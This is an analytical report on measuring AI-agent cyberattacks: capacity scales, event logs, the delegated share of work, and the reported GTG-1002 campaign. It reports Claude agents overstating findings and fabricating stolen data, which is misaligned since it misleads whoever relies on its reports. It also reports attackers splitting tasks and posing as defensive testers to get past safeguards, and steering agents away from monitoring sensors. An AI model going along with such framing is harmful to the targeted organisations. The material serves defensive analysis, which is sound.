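# Measuring the operational capacity of automated cyberattacks: time, concurrency and human involvement

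## What operational capacity means in a cyberattack

Operational capacity is what an attacker can carry out with a given number of people, amount of time and budget. One hobbyist with a free weekend and an intelligence agency with a hundred staff and a year to work may attack the same company, but the company needs very different defences against each.

The idea of operational capacity has gained a second use since attackers began to work with AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes growing evidence of AI use in real attacks. The evidence comes from AI companies' security analyses, which indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools to assist their operations. Some such tools only answer questions or draft text, whereas an AI agent is a language model that chooses and executes actions through tools in a loop, without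 a person approving each one. An attacker can give an agent work that would otherwise take more staff or more time. Operational capacity then includes how much work the agent takes on and how much further the attacker gets because of it.

### Capacity, skill and damage

The American research institute RAND (2024) drew up a five-level scale of operational capacity for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on the theft of AI models. Each level describes an operation by comparing it with a team of a certain size. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same levels.

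| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Already in place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access to the organisation |
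| 4. Standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades, state resources |

In labour terms the levels lie far apart: a few person-weeks at level 2, 100 person-years at level 4.

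RAND deliberately combined headcount, money, expertise and infrastructure into a single scale, and acknowledged that this simplifies. The scale is useful to a security team that wants to know roughly which attackers it can keep out, but less useful for studying AI, which could multiply an attacker's working hours without increasing their expertise. For that purpose, it helps to treat technical skill separately, as the most difficult thing an attacker can do, such as finding a software flaw that nobody else knows about. Capacity is then how much the attacker gets done at or below that level of difficulty.

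Skill and operational capacity can vary independently. Suppose a gang succeeds against a typical company one time in twenty. If it has enough people to attack only one company, its chance of a break-in is 5%. If it can attack thirty similar companies with the same methods, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, with no increase in skill. RAND similarly notes that its estimates of which attacks are feasible apply to a single operation, and that the likelihood of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. Conversely, a brilliant researcher working alone may be able to break into systems that no one else can, but manage only two a year.

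Damage is also distinct from operational capacity. It is what the victim loses, and it depends on who the victim is, how well they have prepared, and what the attacker chooses to do once inside. An attacker with modest capacity can ruin a firm that keeps no backups. A large, expert team may spend a year in a ministry's network only to read its email, and break nothing.

### The stages of an intrusion

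Most descriptions of an intrusion divide it into stages. One influential version comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill Chains* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin. "Kill chain" was originally a military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK, which sorts attackers' actions by their purpose.

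An intrusion into an ordinary company might begin with reconnaissance, in which the attacker picks the target and gathers information about it, such as the e-mail addresses of staff who have spoken at conferences. The attacker then gets into the network, a step called first access. In the intrusions that Lockheed Martin's response team saw between 2004 and 2010, the most common routes were e-mail attachments, websites and USB sticks. The attacker now controls perhaps one employee's computer, installs software to keep that access, and opens a channel for sending it commands.

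The first computer an attacker breaks into seldom holds what they came for. The attacker therefore maps the network, steals account names and passwords, and uses them to move to other machines. The attacker also tries to gain higher privileges, meaning the rights of an administrator, who can read and change what ordinary users cannot. Reaching more machines can help the attacker gain higher privileges, and higher privileges can help them reach more machines, so they may repeat these steps several times. The intrusion ends with theft, when the attacker collects data and sends it out, or with disruption, when the attacker alters, locks or destroys systems.

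Hutchins and colleagues stress that an attacker has to get through every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. If the attacker has an 80% chance of getting through each of five independent stages, the chance of getting through all five is about 33%. A tool that makes success certain at one stage raises this only to about 41%. Even substantial help with a single stage may therefore have little effect on the outcome.

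The choice of list also affects what a claim about automation means. The Lockheed Martin model puts everything after the foothold (moving through the network, finding the data, taking it out) into the last of its seven phases. A claim that AI handled "six of seven phases" could therefore describe an attack in which people did all the work inside the network. In MITRE's current list, by contrast, twelve of the fifteen entries come after first access.

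### Scripts, agents and agent frameworks

Attackers have used automation for decades. Hutchins and colleagues distinguished self-propagating code, such as viruses and worms, from targeted intrusions, which people operated by hand. Once the command channel was open, they wrote, intruders had "hands on the keyboard" inside the network. Code could run unattended as long as it repeated steps its author had fixed in advance, but a person had to choose any step that depended on what the attacker had just found.

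An AI agent loosens that connection. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) compares an agent with a vulnerability scanner, a program that checks systems for known weaknesses. The scanner crawls through a website and flags whatever matches its list of signatures. An agent can judge which parts of the site look promising, write and run an attack made for that site, and interpret the results. The agent's model receives a goal and the findings so far and proposes an action. Software then executes the action and returns the output, which the model uses to propose the next action. A script can also branch, but only at points its author planned in advance.

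The agent framework is the software around the model. It splits a large job into smaller ones, often for several specialised agents, keeps records so that agents can use each other's findings, and runs the tools. Much of it is conventional code, and many of the tools are scanners that attackers already used. When an agent starts a scanner and reads the results, it makes two decisions, and routine automation does everything in between.

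It is harder to tell from outside which work was done by agents and which by people. Mayoral-Vilches discusses XBOW, an AI system for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), which reached the top of a leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform through which outsiders report flaws to companies. The company behind XBOW called it fully autonomous but also said that its security team had reviewed the reports before submission. Mayoral-Vilches concludes from this that the system, with its 1,060 findings, was semi-autonomous at best. He has a competing tool, and his inference goes a little too far. The company said it reviewed the reports because of HackerOne's policy on automated tools. A review required by policy does not show that the system would have failed without it, and criminals are not bound by such a policy. Still, he is right that "no human input" was a poor description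 of what happened.

He also proposes a scale of autonomy from level 0 to level 5, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. The scale is of limited use for attacks. In his table, a level 4 system differs from a level 3 system in that it can also mitigate the flaws it finds, which an attacker has no interest in doing. A single grade would also hide how often people intervened and why.

### Five measures and the Slammer worm

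An observer who wants to describe a campaign, that is, a set of attack activity by one actor with a common aim, can measure five things:

- The delegated share is the fraction of the campaign's work that AI agents did, in a stated unit of work.
- Human interventions are the acts by which an operator, the person who directs the attack, directs, approves, corrects or rescues the agents' work after launch.
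- Time to objective runs from a stated starting event to a stated goal, such as administrator control or the theft of data.
- Concurrency is the number of targets, or of agents, active at the same moment.
- Resources are the people, money, computing and infrastructure that the campaign consumes.

None of these measures is enough alone, and even high scores on several can mislead. The clearest example is more than twenty years old and did not involve AI.

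Shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, a worm later called Slammer, or Sapphire, began to spread through computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the outbreak in a technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, and a journal article, *Inside the Slammer Worm*. The 376-byte program fitted into a single network packet. Each infected machine sent copies to random Internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Moore and colleagues put the total infected at 75,000 or more, and estimate that the worm reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

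The first figure is based on a count. In the first half hour, the researchers recorded 74,856 distinct addresses from which the worm was sending. They call this a lower bound because mistakes in the worm's random-number generator kept many copies from ever probing the addresses they were watching. The 90% figure is not a count, since the researchers could not tell when each machine became infected. It seems to rest on the scanning rate, which passed 55 million probes a second within about three minutes. They estimate that at that rate the worm would cover over 90% of the Internet in a little more than ten minutes.

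A rough calculation suggests the figure is plausible. The Internet of 2003 had about 4.3 billion possible addresses. Random probes at 55 million a second would reach 90% of them in ln(10) × 4.3 billion ÷ 55 million, or about 180 seconds. Adding three minutes to build up to full speed gives a total of about six minutes, without allowing for probes that congested links dropped.

Slammer is extraordinary by the five measures. After its release, the worm needed no human intervention. Its only objective was to copy itself, and it had nearly finished in ten minutes. Tens of thousands of machines were attacking at once. Nobody knows what the author spent, but the program was tiny and much of its code came from a published exploit. The delegated share is zero if only the work of AI agents counts and 100% if the work of any software counts, which is a good reason to exclude routine automation from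 this measure.

Code Red, a worm of July 2001, spread far more slowly than the Slammer worm but infected more machines. The number of machines it had infected took about 37 minutes to double, some 260 times as long as Slammer's, and reached more than 359,000.

Yet Slammer took no great skill to write. Moore and colleagues rate the author's programming as "decent, but not remarkable". RAND's lowest level of capacity includes experienced hackers who launch completely untargeted attacks, and Slammer fits that description. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed because its traffic overloaded networks. The worm carried no destructive code, and the damage followed no evident plan. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said in a San Diego Supercomputer Center announcement that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. That version would have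 spread in much the same way and done far more harm.

Slammer's main limitation was that it could only copy itself to other machines. It exploited one flaw in one family of products, for which Microsoft had already released a patch, and it had no other method to try on patched machines. It did not look for passwords, seek higher privileges or take data on the machines it infected. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the only port it used. This came too late to save the vulnerable machines, but the worm could not switch to another port.

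A few people might spend three months inside one company, work around a dozen obstacles and leave with the customer records. They would look weak beside the Slammer worm on time, concurrency and human intervention. But they would have solved problems that nobody could have programmed a worm to handle, because nobody knew of those problems until the intruders were inside. A campaign that relies on AI agents might resemble either case, so an observer needs a separate test, beyond speed and scale, to distinguish a real gain in capability from faster routine automation.

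## Setting the limits of a campaign and reconstructing who did what

Each of the five measures depends on which events an analyst includes. Two careful analysts can report very different speeds for the same intrusion because one measures from the first break-in and the other from when the AI agents began operating. It is best to write down the campaign's limits before computing anything, and then to list each event and who or what carried it out.

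### Start, end, targets and unit of action

A campaign's start should be an event that left a record, such as the first scan of a target or the first successful login. The choice of event can greatly change the measured duration, as in a campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky described in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), Chinese-speaking attackers broke in by hand at educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, spent about a day on reconnaissance and then went quiet for two weeks. Next they installed an implant that took its commands from a language model, and within three to four days they controlled the accounts that administer the whole network. That period covers only the AI-directed part of the work. Counting from the break-in gives 18 or 19 days, which is how long the defenders had to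 notice the attack.

The end of a campaign can be the last recorded event or the date the observer stopped looking. In the second case, every total is a minimum. For example, the American security company CrowdStrike described 11 days of attacks by a group it calls Vapor Panda, but the campaign was still active when the report came out.

The list of targets needs a rule for what counts as a target. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who broke into one software provider and used that access to extract the data of roughly 200 of its customers. That is one target if the analyst counts break-ins and about 200 if the analyst counts organisations that lost data. The list should also include targets that the attacker tried and failed to enter, because otherwise every campaign would have a success rate of 100%.

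The unit of action matters just as much. Vapor Panda used ARTEX, an open-source agent framework developed in China. The Vanguard USA (2026), which relays reporting by the news site CyberScoop, describes requests as often as every ten seconds and more than 1,500 commands an hour. A request every ten seconds is only 360 an hour. If both rates describe the same activity, each request led to about four commands, or several agents were working at once. An analyst could count requests or commands, but has to use the same unit for people and agents. In a log that a person will read, a better unit is a larger step with its own purpose and result, such as a scan or an approval.

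### The event log

The log has one row per action. This invented example covers part of one day in a campaign against three companies, A, B and C.

| Time | Target | Action | Actor | Result | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | A, B, C | Choice of targets, launch | Human | Agents start work | High (transcript) |
| 09:04 | A, B, C | Decision to scan | Agent | Scanner starts | High (transcript) |
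| 09:05 | A, B, C | Scan | Fixed script | 41 systems respond | High (transcript, targets' logs) |
| 09:31 | A | Attempt at first access | Agent | Failure | High (transcript, A's logs) |
| 09:40 | B | Attempt at first access | Agent | Access | High (transcript, B's logs) |
| 10:15 | B | Approval of next step | Human | Agent continues | High (transcript) |
| 10:16 | B | Move to a second machine | Agent | Access | High (transcript, B's logs) |
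| 11:50 | B | Search for customer records | Unknown | Search succeeds | Actor low, result high (B's logs only) |
| 13:20 | B | Transfer of data to an outside server | Unknown | 3 GB leaves the network | Actor low, result high (B's logs only) |
| 14:05 | C | Attempt at first access | Agent | Agent reports success | Actor high, result low (no trace in C's logs) |

The scan takes up two rows because an agent decided to run it and a conventional program carried it out. "Unknown" is a valid entry for the actor. An analyst who assumed that whoever acted at 10:16 was still acting at 11:50 would raise the agents' total from five rows to seven without any new evidence.

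Confidence in the actor and confidence in the result need separate values, because the evidence for them often comes from different sources. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, uses a similar convention for incident reports, tagging each factual claim as preliminary until it is independently corroborated. He notes that the tag records the status of the evidence, not the plausibility of the claim. The level of confidence an analyst requires can greatly change a total. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of Vapor Panda's targets, but told CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, a figure that includes cases of moderate confidence.

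Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a real list of this kind, made by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 studied a lone operator who used an agent framework with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It listed eight software vulnerabilities and recorded whether the work on each was autonomous or manual, and what resulted. All three autonomous attempts failed. The one theft of data and the one confirmed case of running commands on a target both came from manual attempts. Without the autonomous and manual labels, a reader could easily credit the agent with the theft.

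The list does not show that the operator was better at break-ins than the agent. The agent's attempts failed because the targets required a login or had a necessary feature switched off, which might have stopped a person too. According to the magazine, the agent's research had also led to the choice of vulnerabilities, including those the operator then exploited by hand. A full log would record that choice in a separate row.

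### What each observer can see

Few observers can fill in every column. A model developer has its customers' prompts and its models' tool calls, which are the best evidence of who decided what. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, could tell that the human in one Russian espionage operation stepped in mainly to revise the instruction files for the automated workflows.

But a developer has these records only for its own models, and attackers use models from different developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) describes an attacker who ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model, ran some sessions of Anthropic's coding tool on models from two other companies, and asked Claude to help find places to sell the stolen data. To Anthropic, the campaign might have looked like little more than an attempt to sell data. A developer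 may also have only the attacker's claims about what happened elsewhere. Anthropic reports that criminals who broke into an energy company "claimed" they could control car chargers in customers' homes, without confirming the claim.

A victim, or the security firm that protects it, sees what happens on the victim's machines. In Kaspersky's case, the language model ran on the attackers' own server, and the implant on the victim's machine contained no AI and only executed the commands it received. A command typed by a person would therefore look the same there as one generated by a model. Security firms also see mainly the machines that run their software. The Vanguard USA reports that one ARTEX operator told the agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor, which would steer the attack to where CrowdStrike has the least visibility.

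Sometimes an attacker leaves a server open to anyone who finds its address, and that server can hold the instructions, the plans and the agents' replies in one place. In the South Korean case, CrowdStrike found session histories, configuration files and the AI's stored notes in open directories. One prompt included what were probably the attacker's username and location. Even with these records, the total number of victims remained unconfirmed.

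This evidence comes only from attackers careless enough to leave their servers exposed. CrowdStrike could describe four other agent frameworks in detail because their operators had made the same mistake between May and August 2026, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは* (2026). People who forget to lock a directory may also supervise their agents loosely, or rely on them for skills they lack themselves. Careful attackers might work quite differently, and data from exposed servers can't show whether they do.

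Independent researchers have the least evidence to work with. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how public sources could help detect AI systems that operate outside human control. It notes that outsiders cannot access many of the most informative records, such as the logs of requests to a model, and that a model running on someone's own hardware leaves even fewer external traces.

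The strongest rows in a log therefore draw on two separate records, such as a transcript in which an agent issues a command at 09:40 and a log from the target that shows the command arriving in the same minute. The analyst has to align the clocks before comparing the records. A two-minute error would place the 10:15 approval after the step it approved, and the agent would seem to have acted without permission.

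### Telling an agent from a person or a script

Without a transcript, analysts often use speed to judge whether a person or an agent issued the commands. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, told CyberScoop that hacking by hand typically involves up to 40 commands an hour, compared with more than 1,500 with ARTEX. In an interview with SiliconANGLE at his company's conference, he said another group had used an agent to issue 1,100 commands in 58 minutes.

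Google's analysts saw one ARTEX sequence produce 27 events in 23 seconds, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. That rate rules out a person typing each command, but not a script. On its own, it would be weak evidence of ARTEX, since anyone can match it by pasting thirty prepared commands into a terminal, and the Slammer worm was faster by many orders of magnitude. The analysts had other grounds for linking the sequence to ARTEX.

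Mistaking scripts for agents can badly distort a count if scripts are common. Suppose a firm examines 200 intrusions, 20 run by agents and 180 by people using ordinary scripts. It labels any intrusion with more than 1,000 commands an hour as the work of an agent. This rule catches 18 of the 20 agent intrusions and wrongly flags 18 of the 180 scripted ones. It classifies 90% of each group correctly, but half of the 36 intrusions it attributes to agents are scripted.

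Adaptation is better evidence of an agent than speed is. Meyers added that his team was watching the agent "learn in real time". An analyst can test for this by finding two targets on which the same step gave different results and comparing the commands that followed. If the commands are identical, a fixed script is more likely. If within seconds they correct an unexpected error, or use a name that appeared only in the latest output, an agent is more likely. The test is imperfect because scripts can branch, and agents with the same instructions may behave alike.

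A slow pace does not rule out an agent either, because the agent may be waiting for a long scan to finish or the attacker may have added delays to avoid notice. Bollinger and colleagues rate activity at an inhuman pace as weak evidence of an AI system because it is easy to mimic. They give more weight to signs in the output, such as a system doing far more than its task requires. Their ratings draw on existing literature and 14 expert interviews, and they had no confirmed loss-of-control incidents to test them against.

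Analysts also look at the timing of activity over several days. The attackers in Kaspersky's case restarted their server mostly during business hours, which suggests that a person was looking after it but gives little evidence of who chose the commands between restarts. A night without activity is just as ambiguous, since the operator may have been asleep while an agent waited for approval, or the agent may have reached the usage limit on a model account. Activity around the clock could come from an agent, a script on a timer or people working in shifts.

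The victim's own AI agents complicate this analysis. CrowdStrike (2026) found in its *Threat Hunting Report* that agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its analysts to check as manual activity does, which makes it harder to tell an attack from a customer's normal use of AI. Even when analysts know that an AI agent issued a command, they still have to determine whose agent it was.

Transcripts avoid most of these problems, but not all. In the ARTEX transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered, the operator's messages were labeled "human instruction". Such a label identifies only the channel a message came through, so a log based on the labels overstates human involvement if another program sends messages through that channel. The log understates human involvement if the operator types commands directly into the victim's machine, because the transcript doesn't record them. A transcript is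 also weak evidence of results, as in the last row of the invented log.

Even with good records, how autonomous an attack seems depends a lot on wording. In a product announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) describes an agent that took 726 databases "with no human at the keyboard". iTnews reports that Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group sees no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking with no human involved. Both could be right, because a person can choose the target, launch the agent and then leave the keyboard. An event log would record the launch and the theft in separate rows.

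### Selection bias and the rise in reported attacks

A careful log of one campaign does not show how common such campaigns are, because the public hears only about cases that someone detected and chose to publish. Anthropic calls its cases "the most notable and novel" it has identified and says they are not typical misuse. AI directly carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations Anthropic describes, but because Anthropic chose these cases for being remarkable, the proportion may not hold among all attackers who use Claude.

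Commercial interests affect which cases organisations report and how they describe them. A model developer wants to show that its safeguards work, and Anthropic notes that it disrupted every operation it describes and found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models. Alarming cases also advertise how capable a developer's products are. A security firm gains when customers fear an attack they cannot handle alone. Within a week of its Vapor Panda report, CrowdStrike announced a product that offers companies simulated attacks by AI agents, and it cited its own findings as the reason to buy. A breached company may prefer to blame an extraordinary AI attack rather than an old password, or to say as little as possible. All of these organisations therefore have some reason to stress the role of AI in an attack. This doesn't make their reports false, and they have evidence that nobody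 else has.

CrowdStrike observed roughly 45 "agentic adversary attacks" in September 2026 and 126 in October up to about the 29th, according to CyberScoop as relayed by The Vanguard USA. The October count is 2.8 times the September one, but attacks may not have grown that much. The ratio is the product of growth in the number of attacks, growth in the share that CrowdStrike detects, and any widening of what it counts as agentic. For example, a 40% rise in attacks, a 60% rise in the share detected and a 25% widening of the definition would together produce the same ratio (1.4 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 2.8).

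Better detection is a plausible part of the answer. ARTEX became widely known in October, when three prominent campaigns were made public. CrowdStrike also published markers that the framework leaves behind, such as strings in commands and folder names, as National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) describes. Analysts who know these markers can recognise an agent in an intrusion they would have classed as ordinary a month earlier. Growth in CrowdStrike's customer base explains very little, since the company's recurring revenue rose by 27% in a year, or about 2% a month.

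It is harder to say whether the definition changed between September and October, but CrowdStrike has used several. In February 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that "AI-enabled attacks" had risen by 89%, but an executive summary of the same report gave 89% as the increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" (CrowdStrike, 2026). If a group uses AI in two of its twenty attacks, the first wording covers two attacks and the second covers all twenty. Then in December, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told a television programme for investors that almost half of the attacks the company had tracked in the previous month were "AI-assisted". Thoelcke (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified his figures. An attack could count as AI-assisted because a chatbot drafted an e-mail for it, so this figure does not continue the series of 45 and 126.

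It is also unclear what CrowdStrike counts as one attack. Vapor Panda alone targeted more than 200 organisations in October, so CrowdStrike cannot have counted every target. If it counted the nine organisations where it confirmed activity and the twelve others where it saw the group guessing passwords, that one campaign would account for 21 of the 81 additional attacks, about a quarter of the rise.

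The October count was probably too low in one respect, because victims often discover intrusions weeks late and a count taken before the end of the month would miss attacks that came to light afterwards. Google's investigators had also been finding ARTEX in the hands of several groups since late August, which is separate evidence of real growth. Agentic attacks therefore probably did increase in October, though perhaps by much less than a factor of 2.8. CrowdStrike could refine the estimate by applying its October detection rules and definition to its September records. If that raised the September count from 45 to 90, the real increase would be about 40%.

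## Measuring the share of work delegated to AI agents

Once an event log shows who did what, an analyst can compute the delegated share from two sums. Each task gets a weight that reflects its size. The share is the total weight of the tasks that agents did, divided by the total weight of all the tasks:

D = Σ aᵢwᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of task i, and aᵢ is 1 if an agent did the task and 0 if a person did. If an agent and a person both worked on a task, the analyst splits it into two. The analyst leaves fixed scripts, such as the Slammer worm, out of both sums.

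If the actor is unknown for some tasks, the delegated share is a range. In the invented log of the attack on companies A, B and C, nine tasks remain after the analyst removes the scripted scan. Agents did five, a person did two, and the actor is unknown for the other two. If all tasks are weighted equally, the delegated share is between 5/9 (56%) and 7/9 (78%).

### One campaign in three units

Weighting all tasks equally rarely makes sense, because choosing a target and opening a folder do not take the same amount of work. The usual alternatives are to weight each task by the number of commands, the clock time or the hours a skilled person would have needed. The example campaign is hypothetical and has one operator and one victim.

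| Task | Actor | Commands | Clock time | Skilled-person hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the target and plan | Operator | 0 | 2 h | 2 |
| Map the network | Agents | 900 | 1 h | 10 |
| Get past a login | Operator | 40 | 6 h | 3 |
| Search the databases | Agents | 300 | 2 h | 14 |
| Check the findings | Operator | 10 | 1 h | 1 |
| **Agents' share** | | **1,200 of 1,250 = 96%** | **3 of 12 = 25%** | **24 of 30 = 80%** |

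Someone could truthfully say that AI did either 96% or 25% of this campaign, depending on whether they wanted to alarm or reassure people.

Commands are the easiest unit to count, but counting them overstates the agents' share of the work. An agent may use three commands to list a folder, open a file and list the folder again, while an operator may spend two hours planning without issuing any. The count also depends on how the agent framework divides the work, since testing fifty addresses can take one command or fifty.

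Clock time has the opposite fault, because faster agents get a smaller share for the same work. If these agents had finished in 90 minutes instead of three hours, their share would have dropped from 25% to 14%. Clock time is still worth recording, since it shows how the operator's day was spent and the most time that faster agents could save. When several agents work in parallel, the analyst also has to say whether five agents working for an hour count as one hour or five.

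Skilled-person hours come closest to measuring operational capacity because they estimate how much labour the agents replaced. Each task's weight should be the time a skilled person would need to reach the same result, which can be far less than the time needed to repeat the agent's steps. If an agent reads 10,000 files to find one password, but an expert would have known where to look, the task counts as the time the expert would have needed, not as a month's work. The same rule applies to human work, so the operator's six hours on the login count as three because a skilled person would have finished in that time.

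The drawback is that someone has to estimate these hours. If the estimates for the agents' tasks are double the correct figure, the true share is 67%, and if they are half the correct figure, it is 89%. That range is wide, but the share varies more depending on which of the three units is used.

None of the units measures how much a task mattered. Getting past the login took only 10% of the skilled-person hours, but without it the databases could not have been searched.

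### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known figure for the share of work delegated to AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. During a ten-day investigation, it banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

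The operators had built an agent framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several Claude agents, so that each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests.

An operator entered a target. The agents then mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them, often for several targets at once. If a break-in succeeded, they collected passwords, tried them on other systems, searched databases and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. The operators mainly chose targets and approved major steps. The agents also kept records, which let the operators resume after a break or hand over to a colleague. Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams. Most of the tools were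 ordinary open-source programs for security testing, and the custom work was in connecting them to Claude.

Anthropic concluded that AI had executed "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently". It based this on the pace of operations, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It did not publish a formula, a list of tasks or a unit of measurement.

It is also unclear what the 80 to 90% is a share of. "Tactical work" would exclude choosing the targets and probably building the framework, both of which people did. But Anthropic also puts the human part at 10 to 20% of "total effort", which should include both. If the operators spent much time on strategy and software, the two statements can't both be right. Later accounts dropped the qualifier "tactical". The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* gives the figure as 80 to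 90% "of the operation".

The evidence that Anthropic describes supports a large role for the agents but not a particular percentage. At the peak, the group made thousands of requests at a rate of several a second, so no person was typing them. But 5,000 requests at two a second would take only 42 minutes, and a peak rate is little evidence of what people did during the rest of the campaign. Anthropic also reports that far more data went into the model than text came out, and takes this as confirmation that the AI was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people to read. This is weaker evidence, because someone who pastes in long files and asks for a short summary produces the same imbalance.

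### Recomputing the share from the timing examples

Anthropic published two examples with times for both the AI agents and the humans, so readers can calculate the agents' share of working time. The lowest share comes from combining the shortest agent time with the longest human time, and the highest comes from the opposite combination.

| Work | Agents | Operators | Lowest share | Highest share |
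| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 60 ÷ 70 = 86% | 240 ÷ 242 = 99% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 120 ÷ 140 = 86% | 360 ÷ 365 = 99% |

If longer agent runs had longer reviews, the range narrows to 95–97%. This is not enough to show that Anthropic's headline figure is right, or even too cautious.

The examples can't settle that, partly because they measure time and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the 80 to 90% figure does too. Anthropic also chose the examples, and both describe successful work, although the company confirmed intrusions at only a handful of the roughly 30 targets. When agents get stuck, an operator may have to do much more than read a report and approve it.

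The larger problem is human work that Anthropic couldn't see, since it acknowledges that it could only observe the use of Claude. The operators' minutes in the examples cover reviewing and approving, but not building the framework, studying the targets beforehand or trying out a stolen password by hand. Even a little such work can noticeably lower the share. If agents work for 150 minutes and the operator for six, the agents' share is 96%. Adding 20 minutes of unseen human work would lower it to 85%, the middle of Anthropic's range, and adding 150 minutes instead would lower it to 49%. Unseen work could also raise the share if the group used agents built on other companies' models.

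The measured share also depends on the unit counted. In both examples the operators only review and approve, so counting commands would put the agents' share at 100%.

### Failed and invented results

The GTG-1002 figure is also hard to interpret because some of the agents' work was worthless. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results. This slowed the campaign, according to *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by Irregular, a security company that tests AI systems with their developers. Anthropic writes only that the errors made the operation less effective.

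Whether to count work without a confirmed result depends on what the share is for. A measure of how the labour was divided should include every attempt. People also often fail during intrusions, so it would be unfair to exclude only the agents' failures. A measure of what the agents contributed should include only work with a confirmed result, whether done by agents or people. It is best to report both measures, as an effort share and a result share.

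Suppose that half of what the agents reported from the databases in the invented campaign was fabricated, and that the operator needed four extra hours to find out which half. Those four hours lower the effort share, measured in skilled-person hours, from 80% to 71% (24 of 34). The result share also excludes seven hours of fabricated findings, so it is 63% (17 of 27).

Measuring effort by commands makes a campaign look more autonomous the worse its agents perform. If the agents had needed 1,000 further commands that all failed, their share of effort would have risen from 96% to 98%.

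Marking failed and invented results differently in the log also helps, because operators can at least rule out a route after a failed attempt, whereas an invented success leads them to pursue one that doesn't exist.

Panwar, of the security company CloudSEK, applied a strict rule for confirming results when examining the exposed files of a criminal who ran a group of AI coding agents in July 2026. For each named target in the campaign against cryptocurrency organisations, the investigators looked for secrets or data that the attacker had retrieved, and did not count his own claims of success. Outside that campaign, one sweep covered 6,326 targets and rated three as definitely vulnerable, but Panwar found no case in which it led to control of a machine. The sweep would therefore add thousands of actions if the agents' share of the work were measured by effort, but no break-ins if it were measured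 by results.

The figure for GTG-1002 can't be recalculated in this way because Anthropic did not publish how often Claude's claims were false, only that it happened "frequently". If a tenth of the claims were false, the headline figure would hardly change, but if half were, the agents' share of the useful work could be well below 80%.

### What critics said about the report

Other security researchers immediately challenged Anthropic's account, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a security expert, thought the omission suggested that Anthropic did not want others to check its claims, according to a BleepingComputer article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Others called the report "made up" or argued that it overstated the incident. A security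 consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* considered it mostly showing off, with little value.

The complaint about evidence was fair and still applies to this campaign. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that only Anthropic's monitoring detected the activity. MITRE has since added the case to its catalogue of attacks, but every technique listed under MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* cites the same single source, so the entry adds no independent evidence.

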